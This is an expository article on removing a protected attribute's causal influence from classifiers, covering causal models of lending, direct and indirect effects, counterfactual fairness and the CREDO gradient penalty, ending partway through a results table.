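# Removing a protected attribute's influence from a classifier with causal constraints

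## Classifiers, protected attributes and causal models

A causal constraint on a classifier is a requirement, set before training, about how one of its inputs may affect its output. In work on fairness, the input is usually a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or skin colour that should not influence a decision, and the requirement is that it have no effect. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, give the examples of race in a model that approves loans and skin colour in a face classifier.

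The loan model is the simpler case. Its inputs are the fields of an application form, such as income and postcode, and race has its own field. Under the narrowest definition, the model is free of race's influence if changing only that field leaves the score unchanged. A broader definition also counts influence through the other fields, because an applicant's race may have affected where they live and what they earn, which also affect the score.

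A face classifier, such as one that labels photographs as smiling or not smiling, has no separate input for skin colour. Its inputs are the brightness values of thousands of pixels, and skin colour is a pattern spread over many of them. The classifier would be free of skin colour's influence if it gave the same label to the same face, in the same pose and light, with darker or lighter skin. To check this, someone has to create a second picture of the face with a different skin colour.

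### Scores, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of inputs x and returns a guess about something unknown. In the loan example of the textbook chapter *Classification*, the inputs include credit history and income, and the unknown is whether the applicant will repay the loan. Most classifiers produce a score, such as an estimated 0.83 probability of repayment, and compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. If the probabilities are accurate and a wrong approval costs the lender as much as a wrong refusal, the best threshold is one half. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would set the threshold higher.

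Training searches for a good f. The designer chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss, which is a formula that measures how far a score is from the actual outcome. With squared error, a score of 0.83 gives a loss of (1 − 0.83)² ≈ 0.03 if the borrower repaid and 0.83² ≈ 0.69 if the borrower defaulted. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over past cases. An ordinary loss has no term for race, so if putting weight on the race field slightly reduces the average loss, training will tend to do so.

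The gradient of the score f with respect to an input xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. (Training also uses gradients, but of the loss with respect to the weights.) Suppose the model computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and converts it to a score with the S-shaped curve f = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If race has weight −1 in that sum, the gradient with respect to race is −f(1 − f). This is −0.25 for an applicant with a score of 0.5 and about −0.01 for one with a score of 0.99, because the curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends.

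So a small gradient is weak evidence of a small effect. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, warn that an input can appear to have no effect in flat regions of a network. The problem is a little worse for race when a form codes it as 0 or 1, because the value can then change only by a whole unit. For the applicant at 0.99, that change lowers the score by about 0.017, well above what the gradient suggests.

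### A causal model of a loan application

A classifier's gradient describes only the classifier. Tracing race's influence through income or postcode requires a description of how these variables are related in the world. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which consists of a causal graph and an equation for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents everything the model leaves out. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) treats the equations as assignments, evaluated in order starting with the variables that have no causes in the graph. The graph cannot contain loops.

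In this small model with invented numbers, A is race (0 for a white applicant, 1 for a Black applicant), P is an index of the wealth of the applicant's postcode, M is income in thousands of dollars, and Ŷ is the loan score, this time in points.

P = 60 − 10A + noise

M = 20 + 0.5P − 5A + noise

Ŷ = M + 0.2P − 4A

Arrows run from race to the other three variables, from postcode to income and score, and from income to score. The first two equations are claims about segregated housing and unequal pay. The third is the lender's model, which has no noise term because the same form always yields the same score. If we set the noise to zero to simplify the arithmetic, the white applicant has a postcode index of 60, an income of 50 and a score of 62, while the Black applicant has a postcode index of 50, an income of 40 and a score of 46.

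Race affects the score partly through postcode and income, which are called mediators. These account for 12 of the 16 points that separate the two applicants, and the other 4 come directly from the race field.

Postcode is also a confounder of income and the score, because it causes both and so makes them move together over and above any effect of income on the score. Race is a confounder for the same reason. Suppose the lender wants to know how much an extra $10,000 of income changes a score. Applicants who earn $50,000 score 16 points more than applicants who earn $40,000, but the lender's formula gives one point per thousand dollars, so only 10 of those points come from income. The other 6 arise because the better-paid applicants live in wealthier postcodes (2 points) and have a different entry in the race field (4 points).

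An intervention gives the correct effect of income. The intervention do(M = 50) sets income to 50, regardless of its usual causes. It removes every arrow into income from the graph and replaces the equation for income with a constant. For the Black applicant, it leaves race and postcode unchanged and raises the score from 46 to 56, so the actual effect of the change in income is 10 points.

The arrows in a causal graph can rarely be determined from data alone. As Kilbertus and colleagues point out, the same joint distribution can usually arise from several causal models with different graphs. For example, a graph in which income influences postcode, rather than the reverse, could fit the same records equally well. In that graph, a forced rise in income would also move the applicant to a wealthier postcode, and the score would go up by more than 10. Choosing between the two graphs takes knowledge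 of housing and labour markets.

### The true outcome and the model's output

In lending, the true outcome, Y, is whether the borrower repaid, and the model's output, Ŷ, is the score. The two are easy to confuse, but they have different causes. Redundancy or illness can stop a borrower from repaying, but only the fields on the form can change the score.

An input can cause the network's output Ŷ without causing the true outcome Y, because training favors any correlation that lowers the loss. Kancheti and colleagues draw a graph in which only two of three features affect the true outcome, but all three affect the output of an ordinary network, which uses whatever inputs it has. In one of their examples, a network learns to predict body mass index from data on very active runners who also eat a lot. It may learn that eating more goes with a lower index, which is true of those runners but badly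 wrong for people who do not run.

Something similar could happen with loans. Suppose savings help borrowers make their payments in a bad month, the application form has no question about savings, and savings differ by race because of past discrimination. The race field then improves the predictions, so the network gives it weight, even if two borrowers of different races with the same savings are equally likely to repay. A zero-effect constraint applies to the prediction Ŷ, so it changes the lender's formula without changing what causes borrowers to repay.

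### The network as a causal mechanism

Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that a feedforward network, in which signals run only from input to output, has the form of a structural causal model, because each neuron has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes, which are neurons in the previous layer. Substituting out the hidden layers leaves a single equation, Ŷ = f(x), in which the inputs are the only direct causes. No unrecorded cause can affect Ŷ except through the inputs, so Kancheti and colleagues do not have to assume that there are no hidden confounders between the inputs and the output, an assumption that causal studies of people often cannot avoid.

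Because the model runs on a computer, anyone with access can intervene on it without experimenting on people. They can change the race field on a form, keep the other fields the same, and run the model again. In the toy model, this lowers the white applicant's score from 62 to 58. The 4-point drop is the direct effect of race, meaning the change in the output when race changes and all other inputs stay fixed.

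Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran this kind of test on four open language models acting as mortgage underwriters. They built 8,373 pairs from real applications. The applications in each pair had the same applicant income, debts and loan, and differed only in two neighbourhood fields, local income relative to the metropolitan area and the percentage of minority residents. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, denied 54.7% of the New York applications from majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods, and 34.0% of the same applications when the fields described a mostly white neighbourhood.

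The researchers had switched off random sampling, so a given text always produced the same answer, and the gap can only come from the two fields. The gap reflects both fields together, but the minority percentage is the likelier cause because the researchers matched neighbourhoods closely on income. Race never appeared in the prompt. The neighbourhood was a proxy, a variable that carries information about race and can stand in for it. Earlier audits by Bowen and colleagues and by Cook and Kazinnik, which Agarwal and colleagues summarise, changed the applicant's stated race instead and also found disparities.

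Photographs are harder to rerun with one attribute changed, but neighbouring pixels share causes, such as the lighting, without causing each other. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a paintbrush, which can recolour one patch of an image without changing the patch beside it. So in principle, an experimenter can alter the skin and hold everything else fixed.

When an input is edited to change a protected attribute, the editing itself may affect the model's output. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real face photographs in steps, and reran four models that rate images for quality or appeal. Two of the four gave lower scores whether the skin became lighter or darker. Applying the same shift to everything except the skin lowered those two models' scores about as much. The two models were therefore reacting largely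 to the editing rather than to skin colour, and an experimenter who had only darkened the faces could easily have reported a bias against dark skin.

Rerunning the model also doesn't measure effects that pass through mediators. If the white applicant in the toy example had been Black from birth, the score would have been 46, not the 58 that rerunning the model gives, but only because of the equations for postcode and income. If race shifted the postcode index by 5 points instead of 10, the gap between the two applicants would shrink from 16 points to 12.5, while the lender's model and the 4-point direct effect measured on it would be unchanged. The mediated effects depend on facts about society that can't be learned from the network, even with full access to it.

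### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Much of the fairness literature compares groups without referring to causes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define two of the standard criteria. In both, Ŷ is the decision after the threshold is applied, and Ŷ = 1 means approval.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable outputs across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

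Equalized odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

In lending, the true-positive rate is the share of approvals among people who would repay, and the false-positive rate is the share among people who would default. Take 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Would repay | Would default |
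|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 72 of 80 approved | 2 of 20 approved |
| Group 1 | 45 of 50 approved | 5 of 50 approved |

The lender approves 90% of the good borrowers and 10% of the bad ones in each group, so equalized odds holds. Demographic parity fails because the lender approves 74 people in one group and 50 in the other. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for cases like this, since even a lender with perfect foresight would violate it by approving 80 people in one group and 50 in the other. They add that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

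Real gaps of both kinds are easy to find. For one common class of US home loans in 2023, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to federal figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that face-matching software, which decides whether two pictures show the same person, still performs differently across demographic groups in the US standards agency's tests.

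Checking demographic parity or equalized odds requires only a record of each person's group, outcome and decision. Kilbertus and colleagues call such criteria observational and prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether a protected attribute affects the output through a causal path that people would reject as illegitimate. For example, the four cells in the table above could have come from a model with or without a race field. A lender that has the model can find out whether race directly affects these applicants' scores by changing the race field on the 200 forms and scoring them again.

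## What a zero-effect prior requires

A zero-effect prior is a requirement, set before training, that a chosen effect of an input on the output be zero. The rule "Race must have no effect on the loan score" is too vague to train a model with. The lender may believe that race makes no difference to repayment, or may want the score to ignore race even if it does. The rule may cover only the race field, or also the influence of race through income and postcode. It may apply to applicants on average or to every applicant.

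### A belief about repayment or a demand on the score

Kancheti and colleagues define a domain prior as a property of an input's true effect on the outcome Y. An expert has to supply this property. Most of their examples fit the definition well. An expert may believe that running more miles lowers body mass index, or that the effect of a drug dose follows a U-shaped curve, and may want the network's output Ŷ to follow the same shape. These beliefs can be false, but Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert is right and leave checking to future work.

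Skin colour in face classifiers and race in loan models are on the same list. The definition still fits a classifier that labels smiles, because darker skin does not make a person more or less likely to be smiling. Removing the effect of skin colour on the label therefore also brings the classifier closer to the truth.

A zero-effect prior is harder to justify for loans. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a world in which getting a job depends on a person's qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced. A prejudiced employer rejects a qualified Black applicant but would have hired an equally qualified white one. People without jobs default more often, so race, the protected attribute, is a cause of default in this world. Kusner and colleagues conclude that a lender should not base its decisions on default even if it could predict default perfectly.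 A follow-up paper, *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018), describes the aim as predicting default while leaving out information about unfair events.

Race does affect repayment in that world, so a zero effect would be wrong as a description of Y. It still makes sense to require that race have zero effect on the score, however large its effect on Y is.

Kancheti and colleagues don't distinguish between a claim about the world and a rule for the network. In one experiment they train a network on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and write that race and sex "should have no causal effect". This is reasonable as a rule for the network but would be hard to defend as a claim about American pay.

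The meaning of a loss of accuracy depends on whether the zero-effect prior is a belief or a demand. On a US survey of medical spending, an unconstrained network predicted how much care people use with 86.27% accuracy. Requiring a zero effect of race gave 86.04%, and requiring large effects gave between 83.4% and 85%. If the prior is a belief, these figures are evidence that zero is closer to the truth than the large effects are. If it is a demand, meeting it reduced accuracy by 0.23 percentage points, and even a loss of ten points would not show the demand to be mistaken.

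The labels may also reflect past discrimination, in one of two ways. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes them using an example in which men and women have different recorded repayment rates. The bias is historical if the gap is real and results from structural discrimination, and it is measurement bias if the labels are wrong. Suppose a lender used to write off a Black borrower's loan after one missed payment and a white borrower's after three. Its records would show defaults by Black borrowers who would have caught up.

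With measurement bias, it may be right to believe that race has no effect on repayment even though the records contradict this. A constrained model can then look worse when tested against those records and still be better at picking out people who repay. With historical bias, the constrained model actually predicts less well, and someone is worse off as a result. Kusner and colleagues admit that it may sound unfair to make banks lend at rates that don't match the chances of success. They reply that fair lending could raise the share of successful businesses in the disfavoured group and so weaken the discrimination over time, but they offer no data for this. Both kinds of bias can leave identical records, so a lender needs outside knowledge of how the labels came about to tell them apart.

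Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn the distinction into a rule. Someone first decides which causal routes from the protected attribute to the output are acceptable. The effect on Ŷ must be zero along every forbidden route. Along an acceptable route, it must equal the effect on Y, so the model may reflect a real difference but may not exaggerate it.

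Plečko and Bareinboim apply the rule to COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would re-offend within two years. The direct effect of race on actual re-offending was about zero (−0.08 ± 2.59 percentage points), but being non-white directly raised the predicted rate by 6 points. Being non-white also raised actual re-offending by 5.1 points and the predicted rate by 7.7 points through mediators such as prior offences. These estimates depend on the causal graph they drew. If the graph is right, a zero direct effect is plausible as a belief about re-offending and can also be a requirement for the predictions, which COMPAS did not meet. A zero indirect effect can only be a requirement, because race does affect actual re-offending through the mediators.

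The same applies to lending wherever discrimination has affected people's ability to repay. In those cases, a zero-effect prior must be a constraint on the prediction Ŷ.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A demand for zero effect still has to name an effect. The usual definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001. A smaller model than the one in the previous section, with income as the only mediator, is enough to show how they differ:

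M = 50 − 10A + U

Ŷ = 0.02M − 0.1A

A and M are race and income, coded as before. U averages zero and stands for everything else that affects income. The score Ŷ is in arbitrary units and can exceed 1.

M(a) is the income an applicant would have under do(A = a), and Ŷ(a, m) is the score when race is a and income is m. E[ ] is the average over applicants. The last column of the table shows what remains if the lender deletes the race term and scores applicants by 0.02M alone.

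| Effect of changing A from 0 to 1 | Definition | Original score | Race term deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at income m | E[Ŷ(1, m)] − E[Ŷ(0, m)] | −0.1 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect | E[Ŷ(1, M(0))] − E[Ŷ(0, M(0))] | −0.1 | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Ŷ(0, M(1))] − E[Ŷ(0, M(0))] | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total effect | E[Ŷ(1, M(1))] − E[Ŷ(0, M(0))] | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The controlled direct effect sets everyone's income to the same figure and changes only race. The natural direct effect also changes only race, but leaves each applicant with the income they would have had as a white person. Pearl presents the natural direct effect as a literal translation of the question a US appeals court posed in 1996, whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same.

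For the natural indirect effect, the lender treats everyone as white, but each person's income changes to what it would have been had they been Black. Incomes fall by 10, which lowers the score by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Holding a variable fixed can't isolate this effect, because fixing income blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct one open. Pearl's solution was to use one value of race in the score equation and another in the income equation.

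The total effect is the effect of changing race and letting everything it causes change too. If a lender deletes the race term, both direct effects become zero, but the total effect shrinks only from −0.3 to −0.2.

Real lending data show a similar split. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examines 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022. Denial rates differed by 7.9 percentage points between racial groups. About 77% of that gap ran through financial mediators, and the paper treats the other 23% as a lower bound on direct discrimination. If that bound is right, removing only the direct effect would leave a gap of at most about six points.

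The two direct effects are equal in the table because the score is linear. Suppose instead that the lender deducts 0.1 only from Black applicants who earn less than 45. An applicant with U = 0 would earn 50 if white and 40 if Black. For this applicant, the controlled direct effect is 0 at an income of 50 and −0.1 at 40. The natural direct effect is 0 because it keeps income at 50, where the lender deducts nothing. This lender therefore passes a test for a natural direct effect of zero, even though it directly penalizes Black applicants with low incomes.

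The indirect effect is −0.2 and the total effect is −0.3, so the two natural effects no longer add up to the total. The missing 0.1 is the deduction, which applies only when both race and income change. Pearl's general formula accounts for it by reversing the direct comparison. Changing only race to white for the Black applicant who earns 40 raises the score by 0.1. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect with the attribute already switched to 1. This makes the sum exact, here by counting the whole deduction as indirect. A lender that wants race itself to play no part should therefore require a controlled direct effect of zero at every income.

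The prior can also set the effect to zero along some indirect routes and not others. In the previous section's model, race lowers the score by 16 points along four routes: 4 points directly, 2 through postcode alone, 5 through income alone, and 5 through postcode and then income. A lender that accepts the influence of income but not of postcode would remove the direct effect and the effect through postcode alone, 6 points in all. It would still have to decide whether to remove the 5 points that pass through both variables.

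A path-specific effect is the effect along a chosen set of routes. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) treats total and direct effects as special cases of it, and leaves the choice of routes to ethical standards and context. In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020) give the example of hiring for physically demanding work. An employer may reject applicants for lack of strength, even though gender affects strength, but may not reject them because of how many children they have. Chikahara and colleagues measure the unfair part of gender's effect by changing gender and the number of children together while keeping strength at the value it had under the original gender.

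An effect is "direct" only relative to the variables in the graph. For example, race may have no direct effect on repayment in a graph that includes savings, which the form leaves out. If the graph contains only the fields on the form, the influence that runs through savings counts as a direct effect of race. The belief that race has no direct effect on Y can therefore be true in one graph and false in another for the same borrowers. The requirement on Ŷ is less ambiguous, because the network can use only the inputs it has.

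### Averages and individuals

All four effects in the table are averages, and an average can be zero even when the effects on individuals are large. Suppose a lender subtracts 0.1 from the scores of Black applicants who live in cities and adds 0.1 to the scores of Black applicants who live elsewhere, and half of all applicants live in each. The average direct effect of race is zero, although race changes every Black applicant's score. Kusner and colleagues warn that a constraint on the average would permit a classifier to strongly favour half the people and strongly harm the other half.

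Kancheti and colleagues' own definition has the weakness that positive and negative effects can cancel. Pearl's controlled direct effect has a separate value for each setting of the other inputs, but they average it over all those settings because their priors involve only the constrained input and the output. Their training penalty is stricter than the definition because it adds up the size of the gradient for each training example, so opposite signs cannot cancel.

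A lender can check for direct effects on every applicant by scoring each form twice, once for each race. It can't check effects that pass through mediators this way, because no record shows what an applicant's income would have been had they been of another race. A lender might approve half of all applicants if everyone were white, and also half if everyone were Black. The average effect of race on approvals would then be zero, but race could change nobody's decision or everybody's, with half of the applicants approved only if white and the other half only if Black. Knowing the two approval rates exactly would not be enough to tell these cases apart.

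Chikahara and colleagues call the share of people whose decision would change the probability of individual unfairness. They can't estimate it, but they prove that it is at most twice the value it would have if the two decisions were independent. If both approval rates are 50%, the value under independence is 0.5 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative. If both are 95%, the value under independence is 0.095 and the bound is 0.19.

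Chikahara and colleagues train a classifier to push this bound towards zero. But the bound is small only when the lender would approve nearly everyone in both cases or refuse nearly everyone in both, and a lender has to tell good borrowers from bad ones. The researchers concede that their condition may be too severe, though they report accuracy comparable to an earlier method for individual fairness.

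### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known requirement for individuals is counterfactual fairness: a person's prediction must be the same as it would have been had their protected attribute been different. In Kusner and colleagues' notation, X is the other information about the person, here their income, and Ŷₐ(U) is the output they would get if A were a and their background factors U stayed as they are. The output is counterfactually fair if

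P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Both sides concern the same person, whose actual attribute is a and whose actual information is x. Only the left side uses the person's actual attribute to produce the output.

Checking the condition takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from Pearl. In the model above, the lender gives a Black applicant (A = 1) with an income of 45 a score of 0.02 × 45 − 0.1 = 0.8.

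1. Abduction uses what is known about the applicant to work out the background factors. From 45 = 50 − 10 + U, it follows that U = 5. This person earns 5 more than the average Black applicant.
2. Action replaces the applicant's race with the other value, A = 0.
3. Prediction runs the equations again with the same U. Income becomes 50 + 5 = 55, and the score becomes 0.02 × 55 = 1.1.

The scores of 0.8 and 1.1 differ, so the lender's model is not counterfactually fair. Changing only the race field would have given 0.9, because income would have stayed at 45. If the lender deletes the race term, the applicant's actual score rises to 0.9, but the counterfactual score is still 1.1.

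This comparison holds U fixed and lets income change. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) states that "other things being equal" refers to the background variables. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, at one point explain the definition as keeping all other observed variables the same, which taken literally would test the direct effect. A loan example in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes the distinction correctly. A 27-year-old man with an income of $65,000 has a 60% chance of getting a loan, and replacing "man" with "woman" on the form does not give his counterfactual, because gender affects other entries on the form too.

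Counterfactual fairness can conflict with requiring a zero direct effect, so it is not just a stricter version of that requirement. In the income model, the score 1 + 0.02U is counterfactually fair because race does not affect U. The lender can't see U but can calculate it from income and race, which turns the score into 0.02M + 0.2A. The direct effect is then +0.2, which cancels the indirect effect of −0.2.

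Compare two applicants who both earn 45, one Black and one white. The Black applicant has U = 5 and scores 1.1, while the white applicant has U = −5 and scores 0.9. A lender with a zero direct effect has to give them the same score. A counterfactually fair lender that uses U has to give them different scores, on the view that the Black applicant reached the same income despite a handicap of 10. Kusner and colleagues discuss this kind of case and see no contradiction, since two people with the same income are not one person under two conditions. That is true, but the white applicant may well object. No formula can settle which comparison a lender ought to respect, but a lender that uses a method to remove the total effect has to choose one.

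The abduction step was easy because, for each race, every income corresponds to exactly one value of U. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) call such a model invertible in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*. They need this assumption for their fairness guarantee and acknowledge that it may seem strong. The assumption fails if the form asks only for an income band. A Black applicant who ticks "40 to 50" could have any U from 0 to 10, so the counterfactual income is between 50 and 60 and the counterfactual score is between 1.0 and 1.2. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which uses the same three steps, therefore lets abduction return a set of possible values. Kusner and colleagues use a probability distribution over U, which is why their definition compares probabilities.

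Individual counterfactuals also require more knowledge than averages do. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) ranks nineteen causal definitions of fairness by whether they need observed data, interventions or counterfactuals, and counterfactuals are the most demanding. Even if changing a person's race is meaningful, the equations may be impossible to check. For example, suppose that U is distributed symmetrically around zero and that the true equation for Black applicants is M = 40 − U instead of M = 40 + U, so that whatever raises a white person's income lowers a Black person's.

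Both equations give the same distribution of incomes in each group and the same average total effect of −0.3. But for the applicant who earns 45, the second equation gives a U of −5, a counterfactual income of 45, and a counterfactual score of 0.9 instead of 1.1. We could not distinguish the two equations using any set of loan records or an experiment that assigned race at random.

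## Training a network to ignore race: the gradient penalty

Kancheti and colleagues call their training method CREDO, short for Causal Regularization using Domain Priors. To make a loan model ignore race, CREDO adds a gradient penalty to the training loss that grows with the output's sensitivity to the race field. The simplest version targets the controlled direct effect and needs no causal graph. CREDO can also target the natural direct effect and the total effect. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* that it does not model indirect effects separately.

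### From an average effect to a slope

Write the loan model as f(t, x), where t is the race field and x is everything else on the form. The average direct effect of setting race to t instead of a baseline value t* is

D(t) = E[f(t, X)] − E[f(t*, X)],

where E averages over the other fields of all applicants. CREDO works with the slope of D, which follows in three steps.

1. The second term uses the fixed value t*, so it doesn't change with t and its slope is zero.
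2. The first term is an average of many functions of t, one for each applicant's x, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes.
3. So dD/dt = E[∂f/∂t (t, X)], the average over applicants of the network's own gradient with respect to race.

The second step requires the average to cover the same forms at every value of t. This condition holds because an intervention on the race field leaves the rest of the form unchanged. It would fail if the lender compared actual Black and white applicants, because their incomes and postcodes differ too.

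By definition, D is zero at the baseline. If its slope is zero at every t, D stays at zero, so the zero-effect prior can be expressed as a requirement that the gradient be zero. Kancheti and colleagues prefer gradients to effects partly because the averages in D have no simple formula and would be slow to recompute at every training step. Using gradients also removes the need to choose a baseline.

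### The penalty

For a zero-effect prior, the penalty is

R = (1/N) Σⱼ max{0, ‖∇ⱼf ⊙ M‖₁ − ε},

and training minimizes the usual loss plus λ₁R. Here ∇ⱼf contains the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to every input, evaluated at training example j. M, which no longer stands for income, is a mask with a 1 for race and a 0 for every other input. The symbol ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so only the race slopes remain, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up their absolute values. For priors other than zero, CREDO first subtracts the slope that the expert expects.

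Suppose four applicants have race slopes of −0.3, 0.3, −0.05 and 0.05, and ε is 0.1. The average slope is zero, which indicates no direct effect on average. The penalty is still positive, because the first two slopes each exceed the margin by 0.2 in absolute value and the other two fall within it, so R = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. With ε = 0, a penalty of zero therefore guarantees an average slope of zero at the training examples, but the average slope can be zero however large the penalty is.

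In another respect, the penalty is looser than the definition of D, because it measures each applicant's slope only at that applicant's own race, whereas D evaluates every applicant at every value of t. Kancheti and colleagues assume that every value of the attribute has some chance of occurring with every combination of the other inputs. But in a very segregated city, some postcodes may have almost no white applicants in the training data, and then the penalty barely constrains how the network would treat a white applicant from those postcodes.

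The margin ε leaves small slopes unpenalized. The weight λ₁ sets how much accuracy the lender gives up to reduce the slopes, and a finite λ₁ doesn't guarantee that they reach zero. Kancheti and colleagues choose λ₁ by trying different values, and their choices range from 0.2 for the Adult census data to much larger numbers for other datasets. For COMPAS, the re-offending data from Broward County, they list λ₁ as 5 beside the results but 50 in the training settings, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

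They also found it better to penalize the slopes of the logits, the network's outputs before conversion to probabilities. This is probably because the S-shaped curve described earlier flattens near 0 and 1, so a penalty on probability slopes would shrink if the network's scores moved closer to those extremes, even if the weight on race stayed the same. For example, when race has weight −1, an applicant with a score of 0.99 has a probability slope of only −0.01 but a logit slope of −1.

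The penalty adds a modest amount of computation. On a small housing dataset, 100 passes through the training data took 40.4 seconds with the penalty and 36.0 seconds without it.

### An older penalty with the same purpose

Penalizing input gradients to make a network ignore something predates CREDO. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, wanted to stop networks from giving correct answers for bad reasons. In one experiment, they put a grey square in the corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. Its shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test pictures, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalizing the gradients at the squares overcame the problem.

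Kancheti and colleagues describe their zero-effect penalty as equivalent to this one and don't run a separate comparison. The two penalties have the same purpose but different formulas. Ross and colleagues square the slopes, use no margin, and allow a different mask for each example. Separate masks are useful for photographs because the skin covers different pixels in each one.

They also penalize the slope of the summed log-probabilities of all classes. With two classes, if p is the probability of repayment and w is the slope of the logit with respect to race, the slope of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)w. This is zero at p = 0.5, however large w is. If the decision threshold is one half, the penalty is therefore zero or close to it for the applicants whose decisions race is most likely to change. In practice, penalizing the more confident predictions would probably reduce w for borderline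 applicants too, because the same network scores everyone. CREDO's penalty on logits doesn't rely on this indirect effect.

### When race is a yes/no field

The derivation treated t as a number that could take any value in a range. On the loan form, t is 0 or 1, and the lender cares about the difference f(1, x) − f(0, x). That difference is the integral of the slope of f with respect to t from 0 to 1. No applicant has a value of t between 0 and 1, so the penalty applies to the slope only at the two endpoints.

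The function g(z) = 3z² − 2z³ has slope 6z − 6z², which is zero at both z = 0 and z = 1, even though g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Adding −g(race) to a score would therefore lower it by one point for every Black applicant, but the gradient penalty would be zero.

A network could represent something similar with two neurons. CREDO's experiments use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The combination 2·ReLU(z − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(z − 0.75) is 0 up to z = 0.25, climbs to 1 at z = 0.75, and stays there.

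Penalizing the difference itself removes the problem:

(1/N) Σⱼ |f(1, xⱼ) − f(0, xⱼ)|.

This comparison also scores every applicant under both races, so it avoids the weakness in segregated postcodes. If the form has a separate yes/no field for each racial group, as the COMPAS data does, the comparison should change all the fields together. Otherwise it would score forms that place a person in two mutually exclusive groups.

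In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) compared slopes with differences on 1,000 resampled versions of the COMPAS data. They tuned an ordinary network with a gradient penalty based on CREDO's. The average slope with respect to race fell from 0.32 to 0.00, and the average difference fell from 0.29 to 0.00, so training did not exploit the loophole.

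The slope and the difference did diverge somewhat when a second strong term in the loss kept the network's use of other inputs close to the original. The race slope was then 0.02 but the difference was 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.23. For sex, the slope was 0.01 and the difference 0.11. These figures are in logits, and a difference of 0.08 moves a score near 0.5 by about two percentage points. Training a network only to predict well and keep its slopes small seems to create little pressure to exploit the gap between 0 and 1, but adding another objective can create that pressure. Edström and colleagues recommend penalizing differences whenever differences matter. This is no harder to compute for a yes/no field, so there is little reason to do anything else.

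Other recent methods differ on this choice. *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data* (2025), which deals with people connected in a network, penalizes the gap between outputs under two interventions. *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026), a method for predicting medical outcomes, penalizes the product of an input and the output's slope with respect to it, for inputs that a causal search algorithm doesn't select. If such an input is coded 0, the product is zero whatever the slope. The function 2z − z² has a slope of 2 at 0 and a slope of 0 at 1, so the penalty would be zero at both values even though the function rises by 1 between them. Swapping the codes for the two groups would also change the penalty, which is undesirable if the input is race.

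Slopes can also be used to monitor a classifier after deployment. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) proposes a measure that combines the slope for each input with an estimate of how strongly that input is tied to protected status. The measure can therefore detect influence through proxies, but a flat slope may be misleading in an audit for the same reason as in training.

### What CREDO did to the effects of race and sex

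Kancheti and colleagues tested zero-effect priors on COMPAS, Adult, MEPS (a survey of medical spending) and Law School (a dataset on admissions). The effect error in this table is the root-mean-square distance between the network's estimated direct effect and zero.

| Dataset | Attribute | Effect error, ordinary network | Effect error, CREDO | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
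| COMPAS | African American | 0.055 | 0.016 | 67.90% | 67.09% |
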